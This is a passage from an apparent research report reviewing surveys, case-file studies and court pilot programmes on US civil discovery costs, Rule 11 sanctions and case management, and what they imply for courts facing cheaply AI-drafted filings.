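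Closed-case surveys also have measurement problems. In 1997 the median lawyer on each side attributed half of litigation costs to discovery, about twice the share reported in 2009. Both figures are lawyers' estimates that nobody checked against bills. In 2009, almost a tenth of the plaintiffs' lawyers who gave an estimate put discovery's share at zero, even though they had reported some discovery in the case.

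Very large companies reported far higher costs. The *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), by Lawyers for Civil Justice, the Civil Justice Reform Group and the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, went to every company in the Fortune 200, and almost 20 percent replied. Those that could supply figures for individual major cases reported average discovery costs of about $620,000 to $3 million per case for 2006 to 2008. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, they produced an average of about 5 million pages, of which fewer than 5,000 became exhibits.

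The companies' survey counted a case as major only if it cost more than $250,000, which is close to the 95th percentile in the closed-case survey, so the two surveys describe different parts of the same range. The sponsors similarly argue that the Center's findings may well fit the lawyers it surveyed, many of them in small firms, but don't reflect the experience of large corporations. But the sponsors were business groups campaigning for limits on discovery, and companies with high costs had more reason to reply. The page counts are weak evidence of waste, because parties use documents for much more than trial exhibits. In Lee and Willging's survey, nearly half the lawyers in cases with electronic discovery had used the material to prepare or question witnesses, and fewer than one in five said it had gone unused.

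The Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the Center's questions for cases that closed in late 2018. About half the respondents again said discovery costs had no effect on the likelihood of settlement. But only 91 lawyers replied, which the institute considers too few to support conclusions.

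Closed-case surveys are still useful because they can count requests that never reach a court's docket. In the 2009 survey, plaintiffs' lawyers in cases with requests for admission reported sending a median of 15. A much higher figure in a new survey would suggest that easier drafting had increased the number of requests.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the apparent conflict comes from wording. In addition to their questions about the closed case, Lee and Willging asked lawyers whether "discovery is abused in almost every case in federal court". Between 16 and 23 percent agreed, depending on whom they usually represented, and between 50 and 61 percent disagreed. A lawyer who sees abuse in a third of cases could reasonably call it common and still disagree with that statement. For most statements, the ABA survey also offered only two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, whereas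 around a fifth of the lawyers in the Center's survey chose a neutral answer.

Lawyers asked about their whole career also include memorable cases in their answers. In the Center's survey, 58 percent of lawyers who mainly represent defendants said litigation costs had led at least one of their clients to settle a case they would otherwise have fought. Asked about the closed case, only 2.8 percent of defendants' lawyers said it would not have settled without discovery costs. These answers are compatible, because if the chance of such a settlement is 2.8 percent in each case, a lawyer who has handled 30 cases has a 57 percent chance of having seen at least one.

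Who responds can also affect a survey's results. With a response rate of about 11 percent, the ABA survey may have drawn in lawyers who were unhappy with discovery. Half of its respondents mainly represented defendants and only a quarter mainly represented plaintiffs. Among the plaintiffs' lawyers, 61 percent called discovery too expensive, compared with 82 percent of all respondents. The closed-case survey had a better response rate, but more than half of the lawyers didn't reply. Lee and Willging didn't correct for this because they knew too little about how those lawyers differed from the ones who answered.

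Plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers also complain about different things. In the Center's survey, 64 percent of lawyers who mainly represent plaintiffs said responding parties raise costs through delay and avoidance, compared with 33 percent of those who mainly represent defendants. In the ABA survey, 86 percent of defense lawyers called electronic discovery overly burdensome, compared with 27 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers. When two lawyers both say that abuse is common, one may therefore mean obstruction and the other excessive requests. This supports Lahav's view that parties' descriptions of each other's conduct are unreliable.

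In the Center's survey, 64 percent of lawyers who mainly represent plaintiffs and 56 percent of those who mainly represent defendants nevertheless supported revising the rules to enforce discovery obligations more effectively. A lawyer can be satisfied with discovery in an ordinary case and still think the rules are too weak for cases where it goes badly.

### How judges saw baseless filings

The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) summarizes a 1990 survey of all federal district judges, to which 583 of 751 replied. The Center surveyed judges again in 1995, after the 1993 amendments had made sanctions optional and added the safe harbor. Rauma and Willging's *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges’ Experiences and Views* (2005) covers a third survey, to which 278 of 400 judges replied.

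| Problem with groundless litigation | 1990 | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or small | 75% | 60% | 85% |
| Moderate | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Large or very large | 5% at most | 16% | 3% |

In every survey, most judges thought the problem was small or nonexistent. In the 1990 survey, judges were also asked for numbers, limited to cases in which both sides had lawyers. Of those who gave an estimate, 61 percent had seen ten or fewer groundless papers in the past year, and 11 percent had seen more than 30. According to the Federal Judicial Center's full report, *Rule 11*, 27 percent had issued no Rule 11 sanctions in that year, and more than half of those who had issued any estimated three or fewer.

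The drop in reported problems between 1995 and 2005 is partly due to a change in who received the questionnaire. The 1995 survey went only to judges who had been on the bench long enough to compare the old and new versions of Rule 11, and 40 percent of them reported at least a moderate problem. In 2005 the figure was 15 percent overall but 21 percent among judges appointed before 1992, who are more comparable to the 1995 group.

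Lawyers disagreed with one another much more than judges did. In the 1995 survey by Shapard and colleagues, 39 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers said groundless litigation was not a problem in their federal cases, compared with 10 percent of defendants' lawyers and 3 percent of judges. The gap may partly reflect the kinds of cases each group handles. If baseless filings are concentrated in a few types of case, most judges will see them, but only the lawyers who work in those areas will.

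Seventy percent of judges supported the safe harbor in 1995, and 86 percent did in 2005. Their experience of the old rule helps explain this support. In the 1990 survey, 38 percent said at least half of the requests for sanctions were groundless, and 50 percent said a request usually made the opposing lawyers more contentious. By 2005, 45 percent of the longer-serving judges had seen less Rule 11 activity since the safe harbor took effect, and only 5 percent had seen more. The decline could mean that filers were withdrawing bad papers, or that opponents had given up on a procedure that gave them little in return.

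In 2005, 91 percent of judges opposed making sanctions mandatory again, and 87 percent preferred the existing rule to both the earlier version and a bill in Congress that would have toughened it. The bill would also have suspended lawyers after three violations in the same district. Only 11 percent of judges knew they had encountered a lawyer with that many violations. Nearly half said their district would need a new database to count them, so repeat offenders could easily have gone unnoticed.

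### The controls judges preferred

The 1990 survey asked judges to rate eight ways to manage groundless litigation. The percentages below are from the Federal Judicial Center.

| Control | Judges calling it "very effective" |
|---|---|
| Prompt rulings on motions to dismiss | 51% |
| Prompt rulings on summary judgment | 51% |
| Rule 16 conferences to narrow the issues | 40% |
| Informal warnings | 31% |
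| Rule 11 sanctions | 23% |
| Discovery sanctions under Rules 26 and 37 | 22% |
| Fee awards under section 1927 | 18% |
| Orders shifting the winner's fees to the party that sued | 12% |

The judges gave their highest ratings to methods of managing a case and deciding it early, and rated most penalties lower. Rule 11's rating may understate its value, because judges used it less often than the other methods. About two-thirds of the judges had at some point warned a lawyer that a filing might lead to Rule 11 sanctions, and one judge commented that the rule was most useful as a threat.

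The top three methods also depend on the judge's own time. To rule promptly on a motion to dismiss, a judge has to read the papers soon after they arrive, which is manageable with ten groundless papers a year but much harder with a hundred. In the ABA Section of Litigation survey, 78 percent of lawyers also said that early involvement by judges helps to narrow the issues. Yet 76 percent said judges do not use the available limits on discovery on their own initiative, and 61 percent said lawyers do not typically ask them to.

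### What opinions reveal about deterrence

Judges surveyed in 1990 thought Rule 11 had some deterrent effect, more on complaints than on motions. Fifty-three percent called it moderately or very effective against groundless factual claims in complaints, but only 30 percent said the same about groundless motions to dismiss. About 41 percent thought groundless litigation had become less of a problem since 1983, when the rule became stricter.

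These are informed impressions, but a judge can't observe the papers that people decided not to file. A judge who sees ten groundless papers a year doesn't know whether sanctions prevented another hundred or whether nobody would have paid a lawyer to write them. The survey answers would look the same if drafting costs deterred most groundless filings, as in the earlier worked example. Shapard and colleagues suggest that respondents who saw only a small problem believed Rule 11 was keeping it small, since nearly all of them wanted to keep the rule in some form. This is evidence of what judges and lawyers believed, but they had never seen the rule operate without drafting costs.

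All of these surveys predate generative AI, and they largely leave out people without lawyers. The 1990 survey covered only cases with lawyers on both sides, the 2005 survey asked only about plaintiffs who had lawyers, and Lee and Willging excluded pro se parties from their sample. The low rates of abuse they found therefore describe lawyers far better than they describe pro se litigants.

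## Case-file studies of sanctions

Court files record what parties and judges did, so researchers can use them to check some of the impressions collected in surveys. The most detailed studies cover the period from 1983 to 1993, when Rule 11 was at its strictest. Before 1983, lawyers risked discipline under the rule only for a "wilful violation". The 1983 version required anyone signing a paper to first make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Judges had to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation, even if the filer had withdrawn the paper.

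### How often judges imposed sanctions

For its 1991 report on Rule 11, the Federal Judicial Center searched the computerized dockets of five federal districts. Researchers chose these districts because their dockets were easy to search, and they warn that the five may not be typical. The search covered 55,328 civil cases filed up to mid-1990, starting from January 1987 in four of the districts and from June 1988 in Eastern Michigan. The researchers then read the files of the 980 cases in which a party or judge had raised Rule 11.

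Many of the cases were still open, so the researchers used the age of each case to project how many would eventually involve Rule 11. The projections cover about three years after filing, but only 22 months in Eastern Michigan.

| | Arizona | District of Columbia | Northern Georgia | Eastern Michigan | Western Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil cases searched | 10,776 | 11,695 | 11,809 | 10,946 | 10,102 |
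| Projected share involving Rule 11 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Requests and judges' own orders | 241 | 226 | 213 | 253 | 331 |
| Rulings | 168 | 109 | 167 | 134 | 191 |
| Rulings that imposed sanctions | 44 (26%) | 22 (20%) | 42 (25%) | 41 (31%) | 56 (29%) |
| Median fee award | $2,750 | $3,776 | $1,601 | $1,000 | $1,542 |

Across the five districts, judges imposed sanctions in 205 of 769 rulings, or 27 percent. They never ruled on another 342 requests, even though the case had ended or the underlying issue had been resolved. If those count as failures, about 18 percent of requests succeeded. The Federal Judicial Center suggests that some of the undecided requests were boilerplate that lawyers had added to motions to dismiss, and needed no attention from the judge. Judges issued one ruling imposing sanctions for every 270 cases.

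Studies of other federal courts found similar success rates. A task force examined every Rule 11 request that district courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided in the year to June 1988. Judges granted 26 of 140, or 19 percent. *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992) reports this figure alongside a study of Spokane, Washington, where federal judges granted 19 of 110 requests between 1983 and 1990, or 17 percent. The task force found Rule 11 motions in only about 0.5 percent of pending cases, but it counted one year's activity, while the Center projected activity over most of a case's life.

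Judges in the five districts started only 67 of the 1,264 Rule 11 matters themselves, about 5 percent. Enforcement therefore depended almost entirely on opponents willing to pay for a motion that would probably fail.

Of the 205 rulings that imposed sanctions, 169 awarded fees to the other side and 18 imposed a fine payable to the court. The largest fee award was $50,000, but only 29 exceeded $5,000. Multiplying each district's average award by the share of resolved requests that led to an award gives an expected penalty of roughly $370 to $900 for a challenged paper. These amounts are in 1990 dollars and would be more than twice as large today. The expected penalty would have been higher for a plainly baseless paper, because many requests targeted defensible ones. But a filer risked a penalty only if somebody challenged the paper.

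The risk of sanctions also depended on the judge. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in 57 percent of rulings and another in none. Rates differed significantly between judges in three of the five districts. Some of this variation may reflect the cases rather than the judges, since a judge who dismisses weak claims early gives opponents less reason to seek sanctions. In *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, Kritzer and Zemans compared whole districts and found that structural and situational factors could explain the variation in most kinds of Rule 11 activity.

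From 1983 through 1989, the five districts produced only 66 published opinions on Rule 11, but researchers found 769 rulings in the files for a shorter period. Nationally, just two districts accounted for 38 percent of all published Rule 11 opinions from district courts, so a count of published opinions partly reflects how inclined particular judges are to publish.

### Who received the sanctions

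Plaintiffs were the targets of 59 percent of sanctions requests in the five districts and received 75 percent of the sanctions. This is partly because complaints are easier to attack than answers. A complaint has to put forward facts and a legal theory, while an answer can mostly deny them. Depending on the district, 34 to 54 percent of requests mainly targeted the complaint, and only 4 or 5 percent targeted an answer. The sample also included many recently filed cases, so it overrepresents disputes about early filings.

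Requests against plaintiffs were also more likely to succeed. Judges granted 27 to 36 percent of those they ruled on, compared with 5 to 23 percent of those against defendants. The files can't show whether plaintiffs filed worse papers or judges treated plaintiffs more harshly.

Critics worried most about civil rights cases, where lawyers often ask courts to extend existing law. Rule 11 came up more often in these cases, at a projected rate of 3.6 to 6.9 percent, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 percent for personal injury and similar claims. But in all five districts, judges imposed sanctions on civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers at a lower rate than on everyone else. In Arizona, the rates were 7 percent and 28 percent.

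Thomas Willging, one of the Center's researchers, read the file of every civil rights case in which a judge had imposed sanctions. He found few, if any, in which the punished argument was a reasonable attempt to change the law. One of the more persuasive of these arguments came from a Georgia subcontractor that had bid for work as a minority-owned firm. The general contractor chose another company for that role and accepted a lower bid from the subcontractor for ordinary work. When the other company no longer qualified, the general contractor asked the subcontractor for paperwork as a minority firm. The subcontractor sued for the $208,000 difference between its two bids and alleged a civil rights violation, although its own president testified that the general contractor had no racial motive. The judge awarded the general contractor $15,000.

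More worryingly, the Third Circuit task force found that judges granted 45 percent of requests against civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, but only 9 percent of those against other plaintiffs with lawyers. The sample was small, with only about 25 of the 140 requests coming from civil rights cases of any kind. In Spokane's federal court, non-prisoner civil rights cases made up 5 percent of filings and drew 20 percent of Rule 11 requests, but judges granted these requests at almost the same rate as others.

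A request for sanctions can discourage a lawyer even if the judge would deny it. Hess also surveyed lawyers, and about a quarter of those who practiced mainly in federal court said Rule 11 had made them less willing to bring civil rights claims. Twenty-three percent said they had left out a claim or defense they believed had merit. The group had only 41 lawyers, who were judging their own arguments, but their answers suggest the strict rule deterred some good filings as well as bad ones.

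Judges imposed 22 of the 54 sanctions in civil rights cases on parties without lawyers. The Federal Judicial Center researchers saw little or no formal effort to collect the money from them. In three of the districts, awards below $1,000 were more common against parties with lawyers than against those without. The researchers speculate that judges thought a small award was enough for a lawyer, who also had a reputation to protect, while a party without a lawyer needed a larger one. But a large award deters very little if nobody tries to collect it. Judges in Arizona sometimes instead required prisoners to certify separately that their future papers complied with Rule 11.

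### The cost of arguing about sanctions

A sanctions request starts a dispute of its own, which lawyers call satellite litigation. In the five districts, targets responded in writing to 65 to 74 percent of requests. Judges held hearings on about a tenth of requests in the District of Columbia and nearly half in Eastern Michigan. They explained most of their rulings in written opinions, which together devoted 827 pages to Rule 11. Parties asked judges to reconsider 55 rulings and filed 85 appeals.

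Reconsideration and appeals rarely changed the result. Judges reversed themselves three times on reconsideration. Appeals courts overturned four sanctions and upheld eight, with 39 appeals still pending when the researchers collected their data. They overturned no refusals to impose sanctions, so a judge who wanted to avoid reversal was safer denying sanctions.

The burden on an individual judge was noticeable but manageable. Hess calculates that a typical federal judge in Spokane handled nine Rule 11 requests in 1990, which brought fifteen briefs, seven affidavits and five hearings, four of which also dealt with other motions. But most of this work concerned requests that failed, and the motions lawyers most often challenged under Rule 11 in that court were themselves motions for sanctions.

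Concern about satellite litigation outlasted the strict version of Rule 11. In *Moeck v. Pleasant Valley School District* (2016), defendants filed two Rule 11 motions over allegedly false statements. According to Appellate Law NJ's *Rule 11 Sanctions Are Not to be Imposed for Minor Alleged Offenses* (2016), the Third Circuit wrote that such motions are not favored, partly because they lead to satellite litigation and increase tension between lawyers. That view gives trial judges another reason to deny sanctions motions, including some that may be justified.

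### What changed in 1983 and 1993

The 1983 amendment to Rule 11 led to more litigation about sanctions. The number of published district court opinions on the rule rose every year from 1984 to 1987, then leveled off and fell slightly in 1989. In Spokane's federal court, sanctions requests rose from 4 in 1984 to 16 in 1985, dipped, then climbed to 31 in 1990. Judges there granted 13 percent of requests before 1990 and 29 percent in 1990.

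Whether the amendment reduced groundless filings is less clear. Among the lawyers Hess surveyed who practiced mainly in federal court, 71 percent said they now investigated the facts more before filing, and 63 percent said they did more legal research. But 62 percent thought Rule 11 had not affected the number of frivolous suits, defenses or motions. The extra research could have improved papers that were already acceptable without stopping many bad ones.

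The 1993 amendment reversed much of the earlier change by making sanctions optional and adding the safe harbor. This reduced both the chance of a penalty and its likely size. *Hindsight, Regret, & Safe Harbors* (2004) observes that, if ordinary price theory applied, this should have led to more frivolous lawsuits.

Judges did not report an increase on that scale. In the survey by Shapard and colleagues, less than two years after the amendment, 9 percent of judges said groundless litigation had become a larger problem, 14 percent said it had become smaller and 68 percent saw no change. Among defendants' lawyers, who had most reason to notice baseless complaints, 10 percent saw a larger problem and 12 percent a smaller one. In the 2005 survey by Rauma and Willging, 7 percent of the judges who had served under the old rule said the problem had grown since the amendment, while 25 percent said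 it had shrunk.

These are recollections, and a judge would probably not notice an increase from ten groundless papers a year to twelve, but a large increase would have been hard to miss. The simplest explanation is that the stricter penalties had added little deterrence because drafting costs and lawyers' concern for their reputations already prevented most groundless filings. Another is that the safe harbor made the threat of sanctions more useful by encouraging filers to withdraw bad papers. If the first explanation is right, Rule 11 offers little protection once drafting is cheap, but under the second it could still help if opponents keep sending warnings and filers care about them.

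### Discovery needs a separate count

Rule 11 covered discovery papers until 1993, but lawyers seldom used it to challenge them. In Spokane, 4 percent of Rule 11 requests in federal court and 12 percent of those in state court concerned discovery papers. These figures are weak evidence of how often discovery abuse occurred, since an opponent could already use Rule 26(g) or Rule 37.

A simple count of Rule 37 orders would have the opposite problem. Because the loser of a motion to compel normally pays the other side's fees, many awards follow ordinary disagreements about what a party must produce. A useful count has to separate these awards from penalties for disobeying an order or hiding evidence. It also has to record how many motions the parties settled before a ruling, since a party can refuse to produce documents for months and then hand them over the day before the hearing.

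Sanctions for lost electronic evidence are harder still to interpret. Since 2015, Rule 37(e) has required proof of intent for the most severe sanctions. A fall in severe sanctions after that date could mean that parties were preserving more evidence, or only that judges needed stronger proof to impose them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count how often parties reported lost records as well as how often judges imposed sanctions for the loss.

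The 1993 amendment relaxed Rule 11 but left sanctions under Rule 26(g) mandatory, which allows a useful comparison. If mandatory penalties deter abuse, discovery papers should have declined less in quality than motions did afterward. Testing this would require access to requests that parties exchanged privately, and a way to judge their quality without relying on either side's description.

### Why a low sanction rate is ambiguous

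The number of sanctions is the number of groundless filings multiplied by the share that judges punish, so the same count can result from very different numbers of groundless filings. For example, 40 sanctions in 10,000 cases, close to the rate in the five districts, could mean that lawyers filed 80 groundless papers and judges punished half of them, while the threat of sanctions deterred many more. It could also mean that lawyers filed 1,000 and judges punished 4 percent.

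Counts of formal sanctions also leave out warnings. In Hess's survey, 51 percent of lawyers who practiced mainly in federal court had warned an opponent about Rule 11 at least once. The six federal judges remembered giving 64 informal warnings and believed that 59 had worked. If they were right, the rule had some effects that those counts miss.

Comparing courts that punish at different rates can help separate deterrence from weak enforcement. Spokane's federal and state courts had nearly identical versions of Rule 11. In 1990, federal judges granted 29 percent of sanctions requests and state judges granted 8 percent. Relative to the number of cases filed, federal judges imposed sanctions about 13 times as often. Lawyers attributed the difference partly to state judges' need to win elections. State judges also heard motions in rotation, so the judge who received a sanctions request often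 knew nothing about the case.

Forty-nine percent of lawyers who practiced mainly in state court said Rule 11 had reduced frivolous filings, compared with 38 percent of those who practiced mainly in federal court. If frequent punishment were the main deterrent, the rule should have worked better in federal court. Hess concludes that the data do not appear to support stronger enforcement as a way to get more benefit from the rule. This evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on lawyers' impressions and the two courts heard different kinds of cases.

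A better test would compare judges within the same federal district, where courts generally assign cases at random. Some lawyers would draw a judge who often imposed sanctions, and others one who almost never did. If sanctions deter, lawyers who drew the stricter judges should later file fewer groundless papers, including in front of other judges. Independent lawyers would need to read a random sample of these lawyers' later filings without knowing who the judge was. Reading only the filings that opponents had challenged would miss abuse that nobody had paid to contest.

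Securities cases offer another possible comparison. FBT Gibbons' *Securities Plaintiffs Beware* explains that a 1995 statute requires courts hearing certain private securities suits to make findings about whether each party and lawyer complied with Rule 11, even when no opponent asks. If this mandatory review uncovered many more violations than ordinary motions do in similar cases, the low rate elsewhere would look more like weak enforcement. But securities suits involve well-paid lawyers and large sums, so the result might not apply to a pro se litigant with a small claim.

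AI has made drafting cheaper while Rule 11 has stayed the same, which gives researchers another way to test what limits groundless filings. If these filings barely increase, something other than drafting costs must have been holding them down. Researchers would have to measure the quality of the new filings as well as their number.

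## Pilot programmes that tested active case management

In the Federal Judicial Center's 1990 survey, judges rated early conferences and prompt rulings above every kind of sanction as ways to control groundless litigation. The same year, Congress ordered a test of case management in the Civil Justice Reform Act, which required every federal district court to adopt a plan for reducing cost and delay. Ten pilot districts had to include particular methods, such as early involvement by judges, control of discovery, and matching the amount of management to the needs of the case.

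### The Civil Justice Reform Act

The research organization RAND carried out the official evaluation. *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996) compared the ten pilot districts with ten similar districts that were free to ignore the required methods. Together the twenty districts had about a third of all federal judges and filings, and none of them could opt out of the study. The researchers followed more than 12,000 randomly chosen cases from filing to termination, surveyed the judges, lawyers and litigants, and asked judges to record the time they spent on each case.

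The pilot program had little effect on how long cases took, what they cost, or how satisfied lawyers were, largely because judges changed little about how they worked. Their time sheets showed no change in the average time spent on a civil case, and they overwhelmingly said they managed cases the same way as before the Act. The Act's wording was loose enough for many districts to count their existing practices as compliance, and it provided no effective way to make judges follow the plans. Some judges also saw the Act as an attack on their independence.

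Six of the ten pilot districts planned to assign each case to a track, such as standard or complex, that would help determine how much management it received, but only one did so with a substantial number of cases. Judges and lawyers told the researchers that it was hard to choose the right track from the information available at filing, and that judges preferred to tailor the management themselves.

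Comparing the pilot districts with the comparison districts therefore tested the effect of a weak instruction to manage cases more actively. It provides little evidence about what happens when judges manage cases more actively.

One part of the Act did seem to change behavior. It required a public report every six months on how many old cases each judge had. The number of cases pending for more than three years then fell, even though the total number pending rose. This requirement had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the fall.

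### What early management and deadlines did

Judges in the study varied widely in how they managed cases, so the researchers could also estimate the effects of particular methods. They counted a case as managed early if it had a schedule, a conference, a joint plan or a similar step within six months of filing.

| Method | Time to disposition | Lawyer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Early management | About 1.5 months shorter | Median of 95, compared with 60 in other cases |
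| Setting the trial date early as well | A further 1.5 to 2 months shorter | No consistent separate effect |
| Cutting the discovery period from six months to four | About 1.5 months shorter | About 17 fewer |
| Mandatory early disclosure | No significant change | No significant change |
| Referral to mediation or a similar program | No significant change | No significant change |

Early management shortened cases but made them more expensive. The median cost per litigant was $12,000 in cases managed early and $9,000 in the others. Lawyers did much the same work in less time, but also had to prepare for conferences, travel to court and write extra documents for the judge. Some began discovery in cases that might otherwise have settled soon, because the judge had set a deadline for finishing it.

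Shortening the discovery period reduced both case length and lawyer hours. Kakalik and colleagues estimated that, among cases lasting at least nine months, combining a shorter discovery period with early management and an early trial date could shorten the median case by four to five months, or about 30 percent. The lawyer hours saved by shorter discovery would offset those added by early management, so litigation costs would stay roughly the same.

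Case management affected time far more than cost. It accounted for about half of the variation in case length that the researchers could explain, but only about 5 percent of the explained variation in lawyer hours, which depended much more on the stakes and complexity of the case. This suggests that case management may do little to stop parties from using litigation to run up an opponent's costs.

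### Why discovery plans may matter

RAND later reanalyzed the data for the committee that drafts the civil rules. In *Discovery Management*, Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues (1998) focused on 1,624 cases filed in 1992 and 1993 that lasted more than nine months. They found that early management added lawyer hours only in districts that did not require lawyers to prepare a joint plan for discovery or case management.

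Early management added an estimated 26 to 31 hours of work in districts that did not require a plan. In districts that did, the estimated change was an hour or less, although the margin of error ran from about 20 hours fewer to 28 hours more. Plans also seemed to make cases faster. Early management shortened a typical case by about 104 days when the district required a plan and the judge set a trial date early, and by about 85 days when there was a plan but the judge did not set a trial date early. With neither, the estimated reduction was 29 days, which was not statistically significant after accounting for similarities between cases in the same district.

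Planning may make lawyers more efficient by forcing them to discuss the case before they start work. But Kakalik and colleagues suggest that judges in districts that required plans may also simply have been better managers. The data can't separate these explanations. Court dockets did not reliably record which cases had a plan, so the researchers had to compare districts that required plans with districts that didn't.

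In the most expensive quarter of cases, however, where lawyers spent more than 188 hours per litigant, early management shortened cases significantly only when the judge also set a trial date. This is some evidence that conferences alone are not enough in expensive cases, where the surveys of lawyers suggest the most damaging abuse is concentrated.

The reanalysis also associated limits on interrogatories with about 16 fewer lawyer hours, but only four of the twenty districts had no limit, so the comparison is weak. Good-faith talks before a discovery motion showed no significant benefit. That result leaves out cases where the talks settled every dispute, because it covers only cases in which a party still filed a motion.

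Courts facing AI-drafted filings can't expect to gain all these benefits again, because they already use much of what RAND recommended. Discovery plans became a national requirement in 1993, although districts could at first opt out, and early scheduling orders are now standard too. Judges still decide case by case whether to set shorter discovery periods and early, firm trial dates, so these measures leave more room for improvement.

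### How far the RAND estimates apply

RAND did not assign management methods to cases at random. A judge who sets an early trial date may also push hard for settlement, and a less enthusiastic judge who sets the same date may see a smaller effect. Kakalik and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound on what courts could expect from wider use.

The estimates also leave out many of the cases that matter most for AI-assisted filing. The 1998 analysis excluded most prisoner cases, Social Security appeals, bankruptcy appeals, foreclosures and debt collection, which courts usually manage very little. It also excluded cases that ended before the defendant answered, so it left out baseless complaints that courts dismissed at the outset. It measured cost in lawyer hours, which do not include work done by people without lawyers.

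Kakalik and colleagues also describe a Federal Judicial Center study of 3,000 cases that ended in 1975, in which time limits on discovery shortened cases but increased the amount of discovery, perhaps because lawyers had less time to think about which requests they needed. This doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's findings, because RAND measured hours of work, not the number of requests.

With AI, a party can draft hundreds of document requests on the first day of a four-month discovery period, and a shorter period gives its opponent less time to search for the documents. Deadlines would still prevent a case from dragging on, but they may do much less to control volume than RAND's figures suggest.

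### The employment discovery protocols

The next major pilot was meant to reduce the need for discovery requests. In 2011, a group of lawyers for employees and employers agreed on a list of information that each side should hand over without being asked in cases about adverse actions, such as firing someone. Both sides had 30 days from the defendant's response to the complaint to provide it. They could still use ordinary discovery afterward, but the drafters hoped that an early exchange would focus the dispute and reduce tactical manoeuvring.

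About 75 federal judges adopted the protocols. In their first report for the Federal Judicial Center, in 2015, Emery Lee and Jason Cantone found discovery motions in 12 percent of pilot cases and 21 percent of comparison cases. They found no significant difference in how long the cases took.

*Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action* (Cantone and Lee, 2018), a larger follow-up, compared 869 pilot cases with 873 randomly selected employment discrimination cases from districts where no judge took part. It found a similar gap in motions but a less favorable result on how long cases took.

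| | Pilot cases | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to disposition | 11.5 months | 10.2 months |
| Cases with any discovery motion | 22% | 31% |
| Average discovery motions per case | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Cases with a motion to compel | 10% | 12% |
| Cases with a motion for a protective order | 12% | 25% |

Pilot cases took longer whether they ended in settlement, dismissal, summary judgment or trial. The protocols may not be the cause, because Connecticut supplied 64 percent of the pilot cases that the researchers identified, and cases there may have been slower for other reasons. Outside Connecticut, the median pilot case took 10.6 months, which was not significantly different from the comparison group, although the average was still higher. The safest conclusion is that the protocols did not make cases faster.

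The fall in motions is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it was in motions for protective orders. In employment cases, these orders often set uncontroversial rules for handling confidential information. The Connecticut court typically entered the pilot's model protective order at the start of a case without waiting for a motion, which saved the parties some paperwork but probably didn't prevent many real disputes.

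Motions to compel are a better sign of conflict over discovery. Parties filed them in 14 percent of pilot cases in Connecticut, slightly more than in the comparison group, but in only 5 percent of pilot cases in other districts. Cantone and Lee could not tell whether the lower figure came from the protocols or from other methods that the participating judges used. A judge who settles discovery disputes by telephone, for example, will have few written motions with or without a protocol.

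The Connecticut practice is still a useful model for routine matters. Once a court has written a standard order, it can enter it in a thousand cases almost as easily as in ten, and nobody has to draft, answer or decide a motion. Courts could use standard orders for other requests that almost nobody opposes. They would not help with motions that the other side has good reason to contest.

### The Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot

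A pilot in Arizona and northern Illinois extended early exchange of information from employment disputes to most civil cases. It began in 2017 and ran for three years in each district. Before ordinary discovery, the parties had to provide relevant information whether it helped or hurt their side. The national rules don't require parties to volunteer harmful evidence.

According to Above the Law's *Holy Early Discovery, Batman! You'll Want To Know About This*, parties could opt out of the exchange only by agreeing to conduct no discovery, and could delay it once, by 30 days, if they told the court they were trying to settle.

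The Federal Judicial Center published Lee and Cantone's final report on the pilot in November 2022. The report covered 5,078 cases in Arizona and 12,133 in Illinois. In a regression analysis, which adjusts for measured differences between cases, the pilot was associated with shorter times to disposition. Participation was 65 percent in Arizona and 44 percent in Illinois. Parties filed motions to compel in less than 1 percent of participating cases in Arizona and about 3 percent in Illinois.

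These are the most encouraging results from any of the early-exchange pilots, and they agree with part of the RAND evaluation. RAND found that motions about whether each side had disclosed enough were extremely rare, although critics of mandatory disclosure had predicted a wave of them. The small number of motions does not prove that the parties complied. In RAND's survey, lawyers described half of the mandatory disclosures in their cases as "pro forma". An opponent who receives a useless disclosure may just send an ordinary document request, which would not appear on the docket.

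The participation figures make the results harder to interpret. The exchange was due only after the defendant had responded to the complaint, so cases that ended very early may never have reached it. In others, the parties may have ignored the requirement. A low rate of motions among participating cases does not show how much conflict there was in the rest.

Judges' choices about whether to take part could also have affected the results. The Illinois State Bar Association's *A preliminary review of the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot Program* reports that all the magistrate judges in northern Illinois took part, but only a majority of the district judges did. The district judges who volunteered may already have been more active case managers. The employment protocols had the same weakness, since every participating judge had chosen to use them. A stronger test would assign cases at random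 to the new procedure or the old one, with the same judge handling both.

From March 2020, the pandemic led courts to postpone many trials and hearings, which delayed some pilot cases for reasons unrelated to discovery. Comparing pilot cases with cases that had finished before then would tend to understate the pilot's benefit. The disruption may also have changed settlements and motions in ways that a regression cannot fully correct for.

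Arizona's state courts already used similar disclosure rules, so many lawyers in the federal pilot there were probably familiar with the approach. This may partly explain why participation was higher and motions to compel were rarer than in Illinois. A court introducing the system to lawyers who have never used it would probably see results closer to those in Illinois, at least at first.

### Did the pilot include people without lawyers?

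The District of Arizona's *General Order 17-08* (2020) exempts from the pilot the case categories in Rule 26(a)(1)(B), certain securities suits, and cases transferred to the district for consolidated proceedings. Northern Illinois also exempted patent cases. Above the Law described the exemptions more broadly than the Arizona order does, listing pro se cases among them. Exempting pro se cases would be a serious gap, since those filings have since grown the fastest.

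Rule 26(a)(1)(B) covers suits that prisoners bring without a lawyer and several kinds of case that usually need little discovery, such as reviews of an administrative record. It does not cover pro se cases in general, so someone outside prison who sued a landlord or employer without a lawyer was not exempt under the Arizona order.

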